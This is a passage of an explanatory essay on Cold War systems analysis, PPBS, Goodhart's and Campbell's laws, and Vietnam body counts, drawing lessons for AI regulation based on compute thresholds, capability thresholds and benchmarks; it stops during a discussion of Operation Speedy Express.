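# Lessons from Cold War systems analysis for metric-driven AI regulation

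## Systems analysis, program budgeting and regulation by numbers

Systems analysis is a method for choosing between courses of action. An analyst takes a goal, sets out several ways of reaching it, estimates what each would cost and how far it would advance the goal, and writes down the assumptions behind the estimates so that others can challenge them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit institute, developed the method after 1945, mainly for the US Air Force. Robert McNamara brought it to the Pentagon when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told the civilian agencies to adopt the same approach through the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. The government dropped the civilian system in 1971.

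Governments and companies now use numbers to govern artificial intelligence (AI) too. Some laws attach duties to AI models according to how much computing went into them, companies promise stronger safeguards once a model's dangerous abilities reach a stated level, and both rely on test scores. A bomber force and a language model have little in common, so a lesson from one needs an argument before it applies to the other. But in both cases, the officials in charge care about something hard to observe (the security of a country, the safety of a model) and have to act on something they can count.

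### From RAND to the Pentagon

Systems analysis grew out of wartime operations research, in which scientists worked out how best to use equipment the armed forces already had, for example by calculating the depth at which a charge dropped on a submarine should explode. The Air Force wanted RAND's analysts to work out what to buy for a war that might come ten years later, against an enemy who would also be buying, so the equipment, the budget and even the objective were undecided.

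*Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a RAND handbook that grew out of courses for officers and defence officials, divides the work into formulation, search, evaluation and interpretation. The analyst first decides what the problem is and what would count as solving it, then looks for alternatives and data. The analyst next uses a model (a set of equations, a computer simulation, sometimes a war game with human players) to predict what each alternative would achieve, then asks what the model left out. To deal with uncertainty, a government can delay the decision, gather more information, or keep some flexibility as a hedge. The analyst can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing the doubtful assumptions to see whether the ranking of the options changes, or an a fortiori analysis, tilting the assumptions against the favoured option to see whether it still wins.

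The editors wrote that the method, whatever its weaknesses, gave more fruitful and reliable results than any of its alternatives. But their book also has a chapter on pitfalls, such as substituting a model for the decision-maker and neglecting the subjective elements of a problem. The chapter warns that measures of effectiveness are "inevitably approximate". RAND was already teaching its students some of the objections that critics later raised against the Pentagon.

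Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, wanted to apply this thinking to a whole defence budget, and in 1960 he and Roland McKean published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*. In 1961 McNamara, who had just left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company, made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller and asked him to put the book's ideas into practice. Alain Enthoven, a younger economist from RAND, ran the systems analysis staff, at first under Hitch and from 1965 as an assistant secretary with his own office.

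They came to a department that had no way to connect its plans to its budget, according to *Planning, Programming and Budgeting* (Smith, 1965). The Army, Navy and Air Force each planned for their own needs. The budget listed money under headings such as "Personnel", "Maintenance" and "Construction", and it covered only the next year, although many of the weapons in the plans would not enter service for three, five or ten years. A Secretary could approve a missile without seeing what it would cost to run. The budget also didn't show what the country spent on a mission such as nuclear retaliation, because the bombers were in the Air Force's accounts and the missile submarines were in the Navy's.

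Hitch regrouped the forces by mission, called for detailed studies of the alternatives within each mission, and extended the plan to five years. The fiscal year 1963 budget was the first test of this approach. Smith reports that with these changes, control over management shifted from the services to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which helps explain why the arguments about the method were so heated. Hitch suspected that people who disliked a decision were blaming the technique behind it.

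### The parts of PPBS

Johnson announced the civilian version to his Cabinet on 25 August 1965. In his *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, Johnson (1965) said the new system would let them identify national goals, choose the most urgent, search for the cheapest effective means, see costs beyond the coming year and measure how programs performed. Each agency head was to have a central planning staff. He also warned that "no system, no matter how refined, can make decisions for you."

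The White House (1965) issued a memo the same day directing agency heads to begin at once. In October the Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office, sent instructions to twenty-two agencies and urged seventeen more to consider them. The first spending plans in the new format arrived in May 1966, for a fiscal year fourteen months away. Johnson had called the system revolutionary. Held (1966), in *PPBS comes to Washington*, wrote that it "sounds merely sensible" but accepted that it might be both sensible and revolutionary.

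The method looked more radical when compared with the habits it was meant to replace. Henry Rowen, a former RAND analyst who had become an assistant director of the Budget Bureau, complained that summer that agencies stated their requirements in absolute terms, as a need or a level the country had to attain, and resisted the idea that a program could be larger or smaller. The method cannot work without that idea, because it compares what a little more money would buy in one place with what it would buy in another.

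Suppose a small federal agency oversees safety on lakes and harbours, and its old budget lists salaries, fuel and repairs. Under PPBS, the agency first draws up a *program structure*, which groups its activities by purpose. One program, "preventing deaths in small boats", includes patrols, safety classes and storm warnings, whichever division runs them. The agency may be able to spend up to $2 million more a year on this program, so its analysts next carry out an *analysis of alternatives*, comparing three ways to spend the money.

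| Option | Extra cost per year | Deaths prevented per year (estimate) | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more patrol boats | $2.0 million | 10 | $200,000 |
| Life jackets on loan at marinas | $1.2 million | 8 | $150,000 |
| Safety leaflets | $0.1 million | 1 | $100,000 |

The leaflets have the best ratio but would prevent only one death. Jackets and leaflets together prevent nine deaths for $1.3 million, while the boats prevent ten for $2.0 million. Preventing the tenth death costs another $700,000, and the table does not show whether that is worth paying. Hitch made the same point about bombers in a passage that Smith reproduces. An analyst can say how many more targets two hundred extra bombers would destroy and what they would cost, but can rarely show whether the country should have them.

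The table's figures also depend on an unstated assumption that boaters will wear the jackets they borrow. If only half as many do, the jackets prevent four deaths and the cheaper package prevents five. The boats then save five more lives at $140,000 each and look like the better buy. An analyst should report that the choice depends on how many borrowers wear the jackets, which nobody has measured.

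If the agency's head chooses the jackets and leaflets anyway, the staff write a *program memorandum* setting out the choice, the rejected options and the doubtful assumption, and send it to the Budget Bureau. The *multi-year plan* records the later spending this choice commits the agency to, including another $400,000 in the fourth year to replace worn-out jackets. The plan's first year, $1.3 million, becomes the request in the *budget*. Under the Budget Bureau's calendar, agencies revised their multi-year plans in January, finished their memoranda in spring, adjusted the plans over the summer after guidance from the President, and submitted budget estimates in September.

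### Proxies, thresholds and the numbers used for AI

The number of deaths prevented is close to what the boating agency cares about, but most numbers in government are less direct measures of an agency's purpose. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what one cares about, as an exam mark stands in for learning. A *threshold* is a value or condition that triggers a duty, restriction or action once it is met. Johnson's system relied on proxies wherever an agency could not measure its purpose directly, but his statement set no thresholds.

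AI governance uses both. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers use it to identify powerful models before anyone has tested them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, set a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the harm it might cause.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in policies called safety frameworks. The thresholds are often described in words, and the numbers come from *evaluations*, the structured tests developers use to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. One kind of evaluation is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.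 Developers publish benchmark scores to compare models, and regulators can use them as evidence of what a model can do.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the McNamara fallacy

Three sayings about numbers, all from the 1970s, come up whenever people discuss such schemes. They describe different failures, though people often treat them as equivalent.

In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money in the economy. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England at the time, recalls the episode in an encyclopaedia entry that a central banking blog later reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). An oil shock and a property boom would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he was struck that the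 breakdowns looked worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

In 1971 British banks gained new freedom to compete for deposits. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984, a reprint of his 1970s paper) examines the troubled results. Banks offered such high interest on large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The measured quantity of money rose sharply without anyone having to falsify figures, and without the rise in incomes that the old relationship would have implied. Critics of the Bank of England blamed lax policy for much of the surge, so even this founding case has a rival explanation.

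At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart put the point as a law: any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart (2006) used the same wording to discuss the European Central Bank. The shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. McIntyre (2000) lists her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities among the sources on the law. Her version is broader than Goodhart's and does not mention statistics.

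Goodhart called his remark a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. The slogan leaves out his later point that authorities want to be seen to meet the targets they set, so they may look away when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, arrived at a more pessimistic version in the mid-1970s. The more that officials use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell gave many examples, from police statistics to Soviet factory targets. One of the clearest was a school experiment in Texarkana, where the authorities paid teaching contractors by their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the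 final test, so the scores stopped measuring what the children knew and pupils spent lesson time memorising answers.

Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people in the region distrusted the votes and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. The comparison is a good illustration but weak proof. Campbell himself called his evidence mostly anecdotal, though he still took it seriously.

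The "McNamara fallacy" can occur without anyone cheating or changing their behaviour. Daniel Yankelovich, an opinion researcher, coined the phrase in a 1971 speech about marketing, and the trade magazine *Sales Management* printed his account of it that November. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Daniel Yankelovich* reproduces the passage, which describes four steps. First, people measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Second, they disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value. Third, they presume that the rest is unimportant, which Yankelovich called blindness. Fourth, they treat it as if it did not exist, which he called suicide.

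Later writers usually attach the phrase to Vietnam. According to Jono, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich was also thinking of research on small cars that he had done for Ford in McNamara's time. The company discarded his findings about what the cars meant to people and kept the less telling demographic figures. Yankelovich called McNamara brilliant and dedicated, but objected to applying a good discipline too literally.

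### Three uses of a number

How vulnerable a number is to these failures depends on how people use it. The boating agency, for example, might publish the number of drownings at each harbour every year.

The agency's head may read the figures, along with reports from harbour masters and a study of the weather, and then decide where to send a patrol boat. Here the figures *inform* the decision, and the head can set them aside if the reports suggest something is wrong with them.

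The agency may instead pay each harbour master a bonus for every drowning below the previous year's total. It is then using the number to *reward or punish*, so harbour masters have a reason to care how a doctor classifies a heart attack in the water. Some will buy life jackets, but others may discourage sailing altogether, which lowers the count without making boats any safer.

The agency could also make a rule that any harbour with more than five drownings in a year closes to small boats the next spring. The number then *triggers* an action automatically. Nobody judges the individual case, because the people who wrote the rule decided in advance what should happen. This protects the decision from lobbying and from the temptation to look away that Goodhart described, but an inaccurate count could close a safe harbour.

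Bonuses and triggers also create different incentives. A bonus rewards every reduction in recorded deaths, whatever the total, while a trigger has the most influence on people near the threshold. A harbour master with five drownings in October has good reason to worry about a sixth, but one who expects a single death a year can ignore the rule. A compute threshold in law is also a trigger, which suggests looking for evasion among developers whose models fall close to it.

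These uses soon overlap. Johnson described PPBS purely as a source of information, but it informed budget decisions, so its figures also became a basis for reward, and an agency whose figures looked good could hope for more money. Rowen (1970), in *Assessing the Role of Systematic Decision Making in the Public Sector*, accepted this. He expected agencies to produce biased analysis and wanted their opponents to respond with their own data and analysis, so that the political contest would at least be better informed. This remedy works only where there are figures to dispute, and Rowen had noticed that some officials avoided collecting data even for their own use so that nobody could ask them to hand it over.

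## Choosing weapons and forces in McNamara's Pentagon

Rowen's remedy for biased analysis was more analysis from the other side, and it had its best chance in the Pentagon. The armed services had staffs, data and a strong wish to prove McNamara's civilians wrong, and the two sides were arguing about things that could at least partly be measured. If systems analysis worked anywhere in the 1960s, it should have worked there. Much of the evidence comes from Alain Enthoven, who left the department in January 1969 and had reason to view his old office favorably. He defended its record in a 1969 paper for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress and in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), written with a former aide, K. Wayne Smith.

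### Counting the armies in Europe

Divisions were a poor measure of the military balance in Europe because armies build them in very different sizes. The usual comparison set NATO's 20 to 30 divisions against 160 to 175 on the Soviet side. That gap made a conventional defence look hopeless and became the main argument for keeping tactical nuclear weapons in Europe. Enthoven's analysts counted soldiers and equipment instead, and found that one American division cost as much as three Soviet ones.

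That ratio alone would not have closed the gap, because 25 American-style divisions would count as 75 Soviet ones, fewer than half of 160. The counts of men and equipment mattered more. Enthoven, discussing the work in the 1980s in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, gave the result as approximate parity in men under arms, tanks and guns. Until then, the Army had counted divisions one for one and ignored American superiority in firepower and support, according to Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of the book.

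The cost ratio can only have been rough. Enthoven and Smith complained, as Time noted, that the true cost of an American infantry division was "not really known anywhere in the system", so the Pentagon's cost estimates for Soviet divisions cannot have been very accurate. Cost is also an odd measure of fighting strength, since an army that doubles its soldiers' pay gets no stronger. Still, counting divisions one for one was a mistake whether the true ratio was two to one or four to one. The recount could not show who would win a war, because an attacker chooses the time and place, and equal totals don't help a defender who has too few tanks where the attack comes.

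The analysis succeeded, but it did not settle the argument. By the 1980s people were again describing NATO as hopelessly outnumbered. Enthoven gave American Heritage several reasons: soldiers were used to counting units, many people thought it safest to overestimate an enemy, and some saw a large enemy as a way to get larger forces. He thought the overestimate did harm by persuading governments that strengthening their conventional armies was pointless. He also suspected that it had made the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bolder in 1961, because Khrushchev could see that the Americans felt weak.

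### The flat part of the curve

Enthoven's argument about missiles began with a graph of targets destroyed against dollars spent. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the early missiles have already hit nearly everything worth hitting. Such a curve can reveal a bad purchase by showing that a much larger force would destroy almost no additional targets. However, it has no best point, and it doesn't settle Hitch's question of whether the next weapon is worth having.

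McNamara used this argument against the services in 1961. The Air Force and Navy had proposed a total of 3,569 long-range missiles by 1967. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 1,887, which, with some smaller cuts in aircraft, would save about $10 billion over five years. McNamara's program would cost $31.3 billion over the same period. The memorandum estimates what each force could destroy after a well-planned Soviet attack, using optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions about how many weapons would survive, work properly and reach their targets.

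| Target, 1967 (expected % destroyed) | McNamara's force, median case | Services' force, median case | McNamara's force, pessimistic case | Services' force, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial floor space in the 170 largest cities | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Support airfields | 72 | 96 | 7 | 78 |
| Unprotected intercontinental missile sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
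| Protected intercontinental missile sites | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

The extra 1,682 missiles would have achieved nothing against cities. McNamara concluded that the services' proposals ran into "strongly diminishing returns" and yielded very little extra destruction. That is right for cities but doubtful for some of the other targets. Under pessimistic assumptions, the larger force would destroy 78 percent of the support airfields and the smaller one 7 percent. McNamara thought this case improbable and gave cities and bomber bases priority over other targets, so his choice was defensible. But it rested on those two judgements as much as on diminishing returns, and an Air Force general who disagreed with either could have used the same figures to argue for more missiles.

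As a precaution, McNamara also expanded the capacity to build Minuteman, the Air Force's new land-based missile, to more than 60 a month, so that the country could respond if the Soviet force turned out larger than expected. Enthoven told American Heritage that they never expected to use the additional factory. The extra capacity was still much cheaper than buying missiles to meet a threat that might not appear.

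The number of missiles was a poor guide to security. McNamara wrote that the United States could have three times as many as the Soviet Union and still have an inadequate deterrent if its missiles were unprotected and close together. The same reasoning counted against the B-70, the bomber that the Air Force wanted next. Generals had spent their careers getting aircraft to fly higher, faster and farther, and the B-70 did all three. RAND's studies had instead examined how much of the force would survive a surprise attack and be able to hit back. Bombers sat on a few air bases that missiles could destroy. The Air Force replied that it could launch bombers on a warning and recall them if the warning was false, but Enthoven answered that it had to launch them on a warning because they were so vulnerable.

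### How assured destruction got its numbers

By 1963 the Pentagon was justifying its missile program with the idea of *assured destruction*, which held that American forces should be able to absorb a first strike and still do so much damage in return that no rational Soviet leader would order one. To apply this idea, someone had to decide how much damage was enough.

The systems analysis office calculated how damage would increase with the number of warheads. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a US State Department summary of Enthoven and Smith's account, 100 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the number to 200 would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry, an increase of only 13 percentage points in industrial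 damage. Beyond that, the additional damage fell sharply relative to the cost.

Officials set the required damage at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of industry, which about 200 delivered warheads would achieve. Enthoven and Smith called this a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Officials could see from the curve where further damage would become expensive, but not what would deter the Soviet leadership, since deterrence depends on what those leaders believe and fear. They used the percentages as a proxy for deterrence, and nobody could check how good the proxy was.

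The required damage also changed from year to year. In *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, a memorandum to President Johnson now at the National Security Archive, McNamara (1964) conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was necessary. He then assumed that 55 million deaths and the loss of more than two-thirds of industry would be enough. By January 1968, the required industrial loss had dropped to half of industry.

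A critic inside the government had already noticed that the numbers only loosely supported the argument. In August 1963 a Pentagon paper defended a goal of 1,200 Minuteman missiles for 1969. The critic's comment, which the Office of the Historian has published, reproduces the paper's estimates. These vary the number of Minutemen and hold the submarines, bombers and other missiles constant.

| Damage to the Soviet Union | No Minutemen | 600 | 950 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
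|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population killed, expected case | 47% | 59% | 68% | 71% | 73% |
| Population killed, pessimistic case | 17% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| Industry destroyed, expected case | 57% | 70% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Industry destroyed, pessimistic case | 30% | 32% | 45% | 51% | 55% |

In the expected case, the United States could have met the later standard without any Minuteman missiles, so by that standard the case for the missile depended on the pessimistic estimates. Under those estimates, 950 missiles would have failed to meet a requirement to destroy half of Soviet industry, and 1,200 would have just met it. A small change in the requirement would have changed the number of missiles needed by hundreds.

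The critic pointed out that the pessimistic case needed six things to go wrong together, among them a larger Soviet force, better Soviet defences and less reliable American missiles. Even if each had an even chance, all six would coincide only once in 64 times. That calculation assumes the six are independent. Some could easily go together, since a larger Soviet force would also destroy more American missiles on the ground, so the pessimistic case may have been more likely than that. But the Pentagon's paper did not address how likely its worst case was, even though the 250 missiles between the two options cost about a billion dollars over five years.

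The critic also compared the justifications given for the missiles from 1961 to 1963. In 1961 they were for controlled attacks on Soviet forces. The emphasis moved to limiting damage to the United States in 1962 and to assured destruction in 1963. The planned missile total stayed between 1,972 and 2,163, while the number of most urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750. One explanation was that McNamara thought the services would accept no fewer missiles. The critic expected Enthoven to respond to the comment by finding a way to "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

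Later events fit that suspicion. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a 1967 speech, McNamara listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 missiles on Polaris submarines. His 1961 draft memorandum, written before assured destruction became the main argument, had recommended exactly those totals for 1967. The 1961 estimate may have been a good one, but assured destruction cannot have determined a force that McNamara had already chosen.

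The analysis was more convincing when it ruled something out. The 1963 paper estimated that even 1,950 Minutemen and $80 billion of defences could not keep American casualties in a nuclear war below 30 million. That was a strong reason to stop trying for a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, and it did not depend on picking an exact percentage. McNamara used assured destruction to explain his choices and to refuse requests for more. Although it looked like a threshold, it did not automatically determine what to buy.

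### A crude index and an open invitation

Tactical aircraft were harder to add up than missiles. Time reported that military and civilian planners took from 1961 to 1966 just to agree on how to inventory them. Enthoven's office compared air forces with a payload index, which gives more weight to aircraft that can carry more bombs. A force of 60 aircraft that carry five tons each would score higher than a force of 100 that carry two tons each, because it can carry 300 tons rather than 200.

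The index leaves out accuracy, the chance of getting past enemy defences and the number of flights an aircraft can make in a week. A fighter built to shoot down other aircraft might score close to zero. Enthoven admitted that the index was crude and invited its critics to propose a better one.

That was a fair reply to anyone who preferred to count aircraft, because a plain count is also an index that weights every aircraft equally. It was less fair to a pilot who thought accuracy mattered more than tonnage but had no data to prove it. The pilot might be right, but a debate limited to rival indexes would leave the point out. The invitation works best when the people who issue it also fund the missing measurements.

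### The working rules

In his 1969 paper, Enthoven set out the conditions he thought made systems analysis useful. Analysis should serve the decision-maker's judgement, not replace it. Analysts should state their assumptions openly, and opponents should be able to check the calculations. The head of the agency has to use the results.

Openness matters because people can use a calculation to justify a decision they have already made. Kahn and Mann (1957) taught this to Air Force officers in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, years before McNamara reached the Pentagon. They distinguished an intuitive judgement, which is as good as the person making it, from a "considered opinion", whose reasoning is explicit and usually quantitative. At worst, they warned, a considered opinion is a long and misleading rationalisation of a position fixed in advance. Its advantage is that the audience can see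 the reasoning and so has some chance of reaching its own conclusion.

McNamara followed this advice in his 1961 memorandum. He printed the Navy's and Air Force's numbers in red beneath his own and rounded the target estimates to the nearest 50 "to avoid a misleading impression of accuracy". The 1963 critic could work out the odds of the pessimistic case only because the Pentagon had listed what went into it. Enthoven also had his analysts cleared to study the basic intelligence data themselves, and his office made its own cost estimates, which were considerably higher than the services' for the B-70 and for missile defence.

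People may not act on the result of a calculation even when they can check it. The 1963 critic made a good case for fewer missiles but then dropped the matter, partly because a cut would have saved only $50 million in the coming year and partly because it would have given the administration's political opponents something to attack.

The system also depended heavily on the Secretary of Defense. Enthoven told American Heritage that independent evaluation works only under a Secretary "who wants it and believes in it", and he recalled that General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, had seen no need for it. McNamara wanted it, and under him the method helped ideas that had no powerful sponsor. Parts of the Navy resisted the Polaris submarine because they feared it would take money from their other programs. Army officers who proposed moving troops by air got a cool reception from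 their superiors until McNamara's office encouraged them. By Enthoven's account, after Richard Nixon became President in 1969, his administration handed much of the decision-making back to the military. Hardly anyone in Congress objected, because cost-effectiveness had no lobby and often threatened bases and factories in members' districts.

### Models that nobody had tested

A more basic objection came from RAND itself. *Models, Data, and War* (Stockfisch, 1975) examined the models the Defense Department used to study conventional war and found that hard data from realistic field trials were "virtually nonexistent".

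The detailed models simulate a small fight, such as one between tanks. They multiply the chance that a shot hits by the chance that a hit destroys the target. If a tank hits half the time and 60 percent of its hits destroy the target, each shot has a 30 percent chance of destroying it. Engineers can use a test range to estimate how often a hit destroys the target, but how often a shot hits depends on frightened crews, smoke, rough ground and enemy fire, and the Pentagon had done very little testing under anything like those conditions.

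Models of whole campaigns mostly relied on *firepower scores*. An analyst gives each type of weapon a score, based on factors such as the area its shells can cover and the ammunition it is likely to fire, and adds up the scores for each army. The simulation uses the ratio of the totals to calculate casualties and the movement of the front line. The scores had earlier been used in manoeuvres and war games, where players need a rule for deciding who has won an engagement. In some studies, analysts came to treat them as a measure of armies' real strength.

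Combining infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft in one total means deciding how much each is worth relative to the others. Stockfisch argued that this required far more knowledge about war than anyone had, and that even much better data would probably not make the method work. Anyone who saw only the total could not see the guesswork in the weights. Errors could also spread, because one organisation would treat the untested output of another's model as fact and use it in its own.

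This weakens the NATO recount wherever it credited the Americans with superior firepower, though it does less harm to the plain counts of soldiers, tanks and guns. It also exposes a gap in Enthoven's rules. Opponents can agree on every step of a calculation while both rely on the same untested figure, so adversary review catches bias and bad arithmetic much more easily than it catches gaps in what both sides know.

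Stockfisch wanted the Pentagon to keep using quantitative methods, which he thought could be a great help and had not yet reached their potential. But he wanted it to move a large share of its talent from building models to field trials and the study of past wars. In the meantime, anyone shown a number should ask whether it came from a measurement or a model, whether anyone had tested the model independently, and how officials had filtered the data on its way up the hierarchy. If the number rested on an opinion, they should ask whose it was and which institution that person belonged to. He put much of the blame on the decision-makers, who had created the pressures that produced such work.

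### Contracts, and who gets the credit

Good analysis before a decision did not ensure that the weapon would turn out as planned. The best-known failure was the TFX, later called the F-111, which McNamara ordered as a single aircraft for the Air Force and the Navy to save money. The Navy's version became too heavy to operate well from carriers, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968.

The problem with the C-5A transport plane was its price. McNamara wanted to stop the practice of understating a weapon's cost to get it approved, so he had companies compete for a single contract covering both development and production, at a price fixed in advance except for inflation. Lockheed won with a bid far below what the plane cost to build. Enthoven told American Heritage that the company had expected to renegotiate. When the government held it to the contract, Lockheed faced huge losses. The defence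 industry then campaigned against this kind of contract and eventually got rid of it.

Enthoven, who was defending his own department's policy, still thought the idea was right. He pointed out that Boeing, which had lost the competition with what he considered a more honest bid, went on to develop the 747, a plane of similar size, at the cost and in the time it had estimated. As he told it, the bid stopped being a good estimate of the cost once the lowest bid won the contract. This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, although he did not call it one.

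Enthoven conceded in his 1969 paper that the major changes in American forces would have happened without PPBS. The dates support him, since Kennedy and McNamara decided to speed up Polaris and Minuteman at the start of the administration, before the new system was first tested in the fiscal year 1963 budget. The case against the B-70 came mainly from earlier RAND studies. The Pentagon's record is therefore better evidence for comparing alternatives, under a Secretary who wanted the answers, than for the budget system that developed around the comparisons. When Johnson ordered the civilian agencies to adopt that system within months, they had no comparable decade of studies to put into it.

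## The body count and the strategy of attrition in Vietnam

McNamara's analysts planned for a nuclear war that never happened, so nobody found out whether their percentages were right. In Vietnam the Army fought every day, and its commanders had to say whether they were winning. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation on how the Army measured its progress in Vietnam, describes how generals in France in 1944 tracked the ground they held and, when the advance stalled, the number of hedgerows they had taken. South Vietnam had no front line, so commanders there could not measure progress the same way.

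Washington never allowed a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so the military turned to attrition inside South Vietnam, where it faced both the southern guerrillas of the Viet Cong and regular troops from the North. According to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, the reasoning was that if the communists lost men faster than they could replace them, their force would shrink until they saw no chance of winning and gave up.

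In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General Westmoreland his goals for the year. Westmoreland headed the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. He was to increase the number of people living in secure areas, pacify more of the countryside (bring it under the South Vietnamese government's control), and wear down the enemy at a rate "as high as their capability to put men into the field". Daddis reports that Westmoreland treated these goals as a sequence, with attrition first and pacification afterwards.

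The *crossover point* was the moment when enemy losses would begin to exceed replacements. Suppose the enemy has 200,000 soldiers, adds 8,000 a month and loses 10,000. The force shrinks by 2,000 a month and takes more than four years to halve. If its commanders then avoid battle and cut their losses to 6,000 a month, the force grows by 2,000 a month, even though the Americans are fighting as well as before.

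The body count could mislead MACV in three ways. Officers could report bodies that did not exist. The bodies could be real but a poor proxy for progress, because some belonged to farmers or because killing soldiers did little to win villages over to the government. Or the theory of attrition could be wrong, so that even an accurate count of dead soldiers would keep rising while victory came no closer. Inspectors can catch false reports and a better measure can replace a poor proxy, but neither helps if the theory is wrong.

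### Making the count

After a fight, the unit involved reported the enemy dead, and headquarters added up the reports. MACV then added an estimate of the wounded men who had escaped but would die or be permanently disabled. According to Moïse, it assumed 28 of these for every 100 known dead, and by 1967 it had raised the figure to 35. At the later rate, 1,000 reported deaths became 1,350 enemy losses, even if some of the reports were false.

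Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled how officers invented body counts. People would radio him after a battle to ask for his count. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 so they would stop asking.

A low count could keep an officer from being promoted. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), which defends the count against some of its critics, adds that officers usually held a field command for only six or twelve months. That was too short a time to build support for the government in a district. But a commander could go looking for the enemy, and the body count was the one measure he could reliably change before his superiors wrote his evaluation.

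Frank Jones of the US Army War College describes a 1974 survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had run operations analysis at MACV. Kinnard sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Of the 64 percent who replied, 61 percent said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general, whose comment appears in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders had filed false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning to avoid losing their commands.

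These men had risen in the system they were criticising, which makes their admission more credible. But we can't tell from "often inflated" how large the exaggeration was, and a third of the generals did not answer.

The inflation probably distorted the total less than one would expect. Moïse argues that deaths nobody could count at least roughly offset the false claims. These included deaths from bombing, disease and wounds, and deaths where comrades had carried off the bodies. Askonas thinks the total was off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, because most of the inflation came from small patrols, while artillery and bombing accounted for more of the count and officers assessed those results more carefully.

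Moïse's explanation is more convincing, because troops could seldom inspect what the shells had hit. In a July 1967 article, the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office estimated that about 65 percent of the tonnage of bombs and shells fell on places where the enemy might be, usually without reliable information that anyone was there (reprinted in Thayer, 1975, *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*). The analysts had too little evidence for a firm estimate, but thought this fire might have killed as few as 50 to 100 enemy soldiers in 1966. It cost about $2.2 billion a year, and unexploded shells gave the enemy material for mines.

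Even if the errors did cancel out, such a total is no use for comparing units. MACV could not tell a battalion that had fought well from one that had made up its figures, yet officers' careers depended on this comparison.

The theory also required an estimate of enemy strength, which was supposed to be falling, and the pressure to distort that estimate came from the top. MACV reported 112,760 guerrillas and militia in May 1966 and left the figure unchanged until October 1967. By the spring of 1967, its own intelligence staff wanted to raise the figures for these groups by more than half and double the figure for political workers. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the President would react.

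That summer the CIA pressed for higher figures. Even the lowest estimates that MACV's analysts could argue for were well over 400,000, against a published total of 297,000. MACV dropped the militias and political workers from the total, which fell to 235,852 in October. It then began to favor low numbers for regular troops too. When the communists launched their Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501. Moïse thinks honest reporting might have led people to take warnings of the offensive more seriously.

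### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969 the Army's 9th Infantry Division, which Major General Julian Ewell commanded for most of that time, fought a campaign called Speedy Express in the densely populated Mekong Delta. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans, but it captured only 748 weapons. In March 1969 it claimed 76 enemy dead for each American, when the usual ratio was about ten to one. The journalist Nick Turse assembled these figures from Army archives and interviews in an investigation for Type Investigations (2008).

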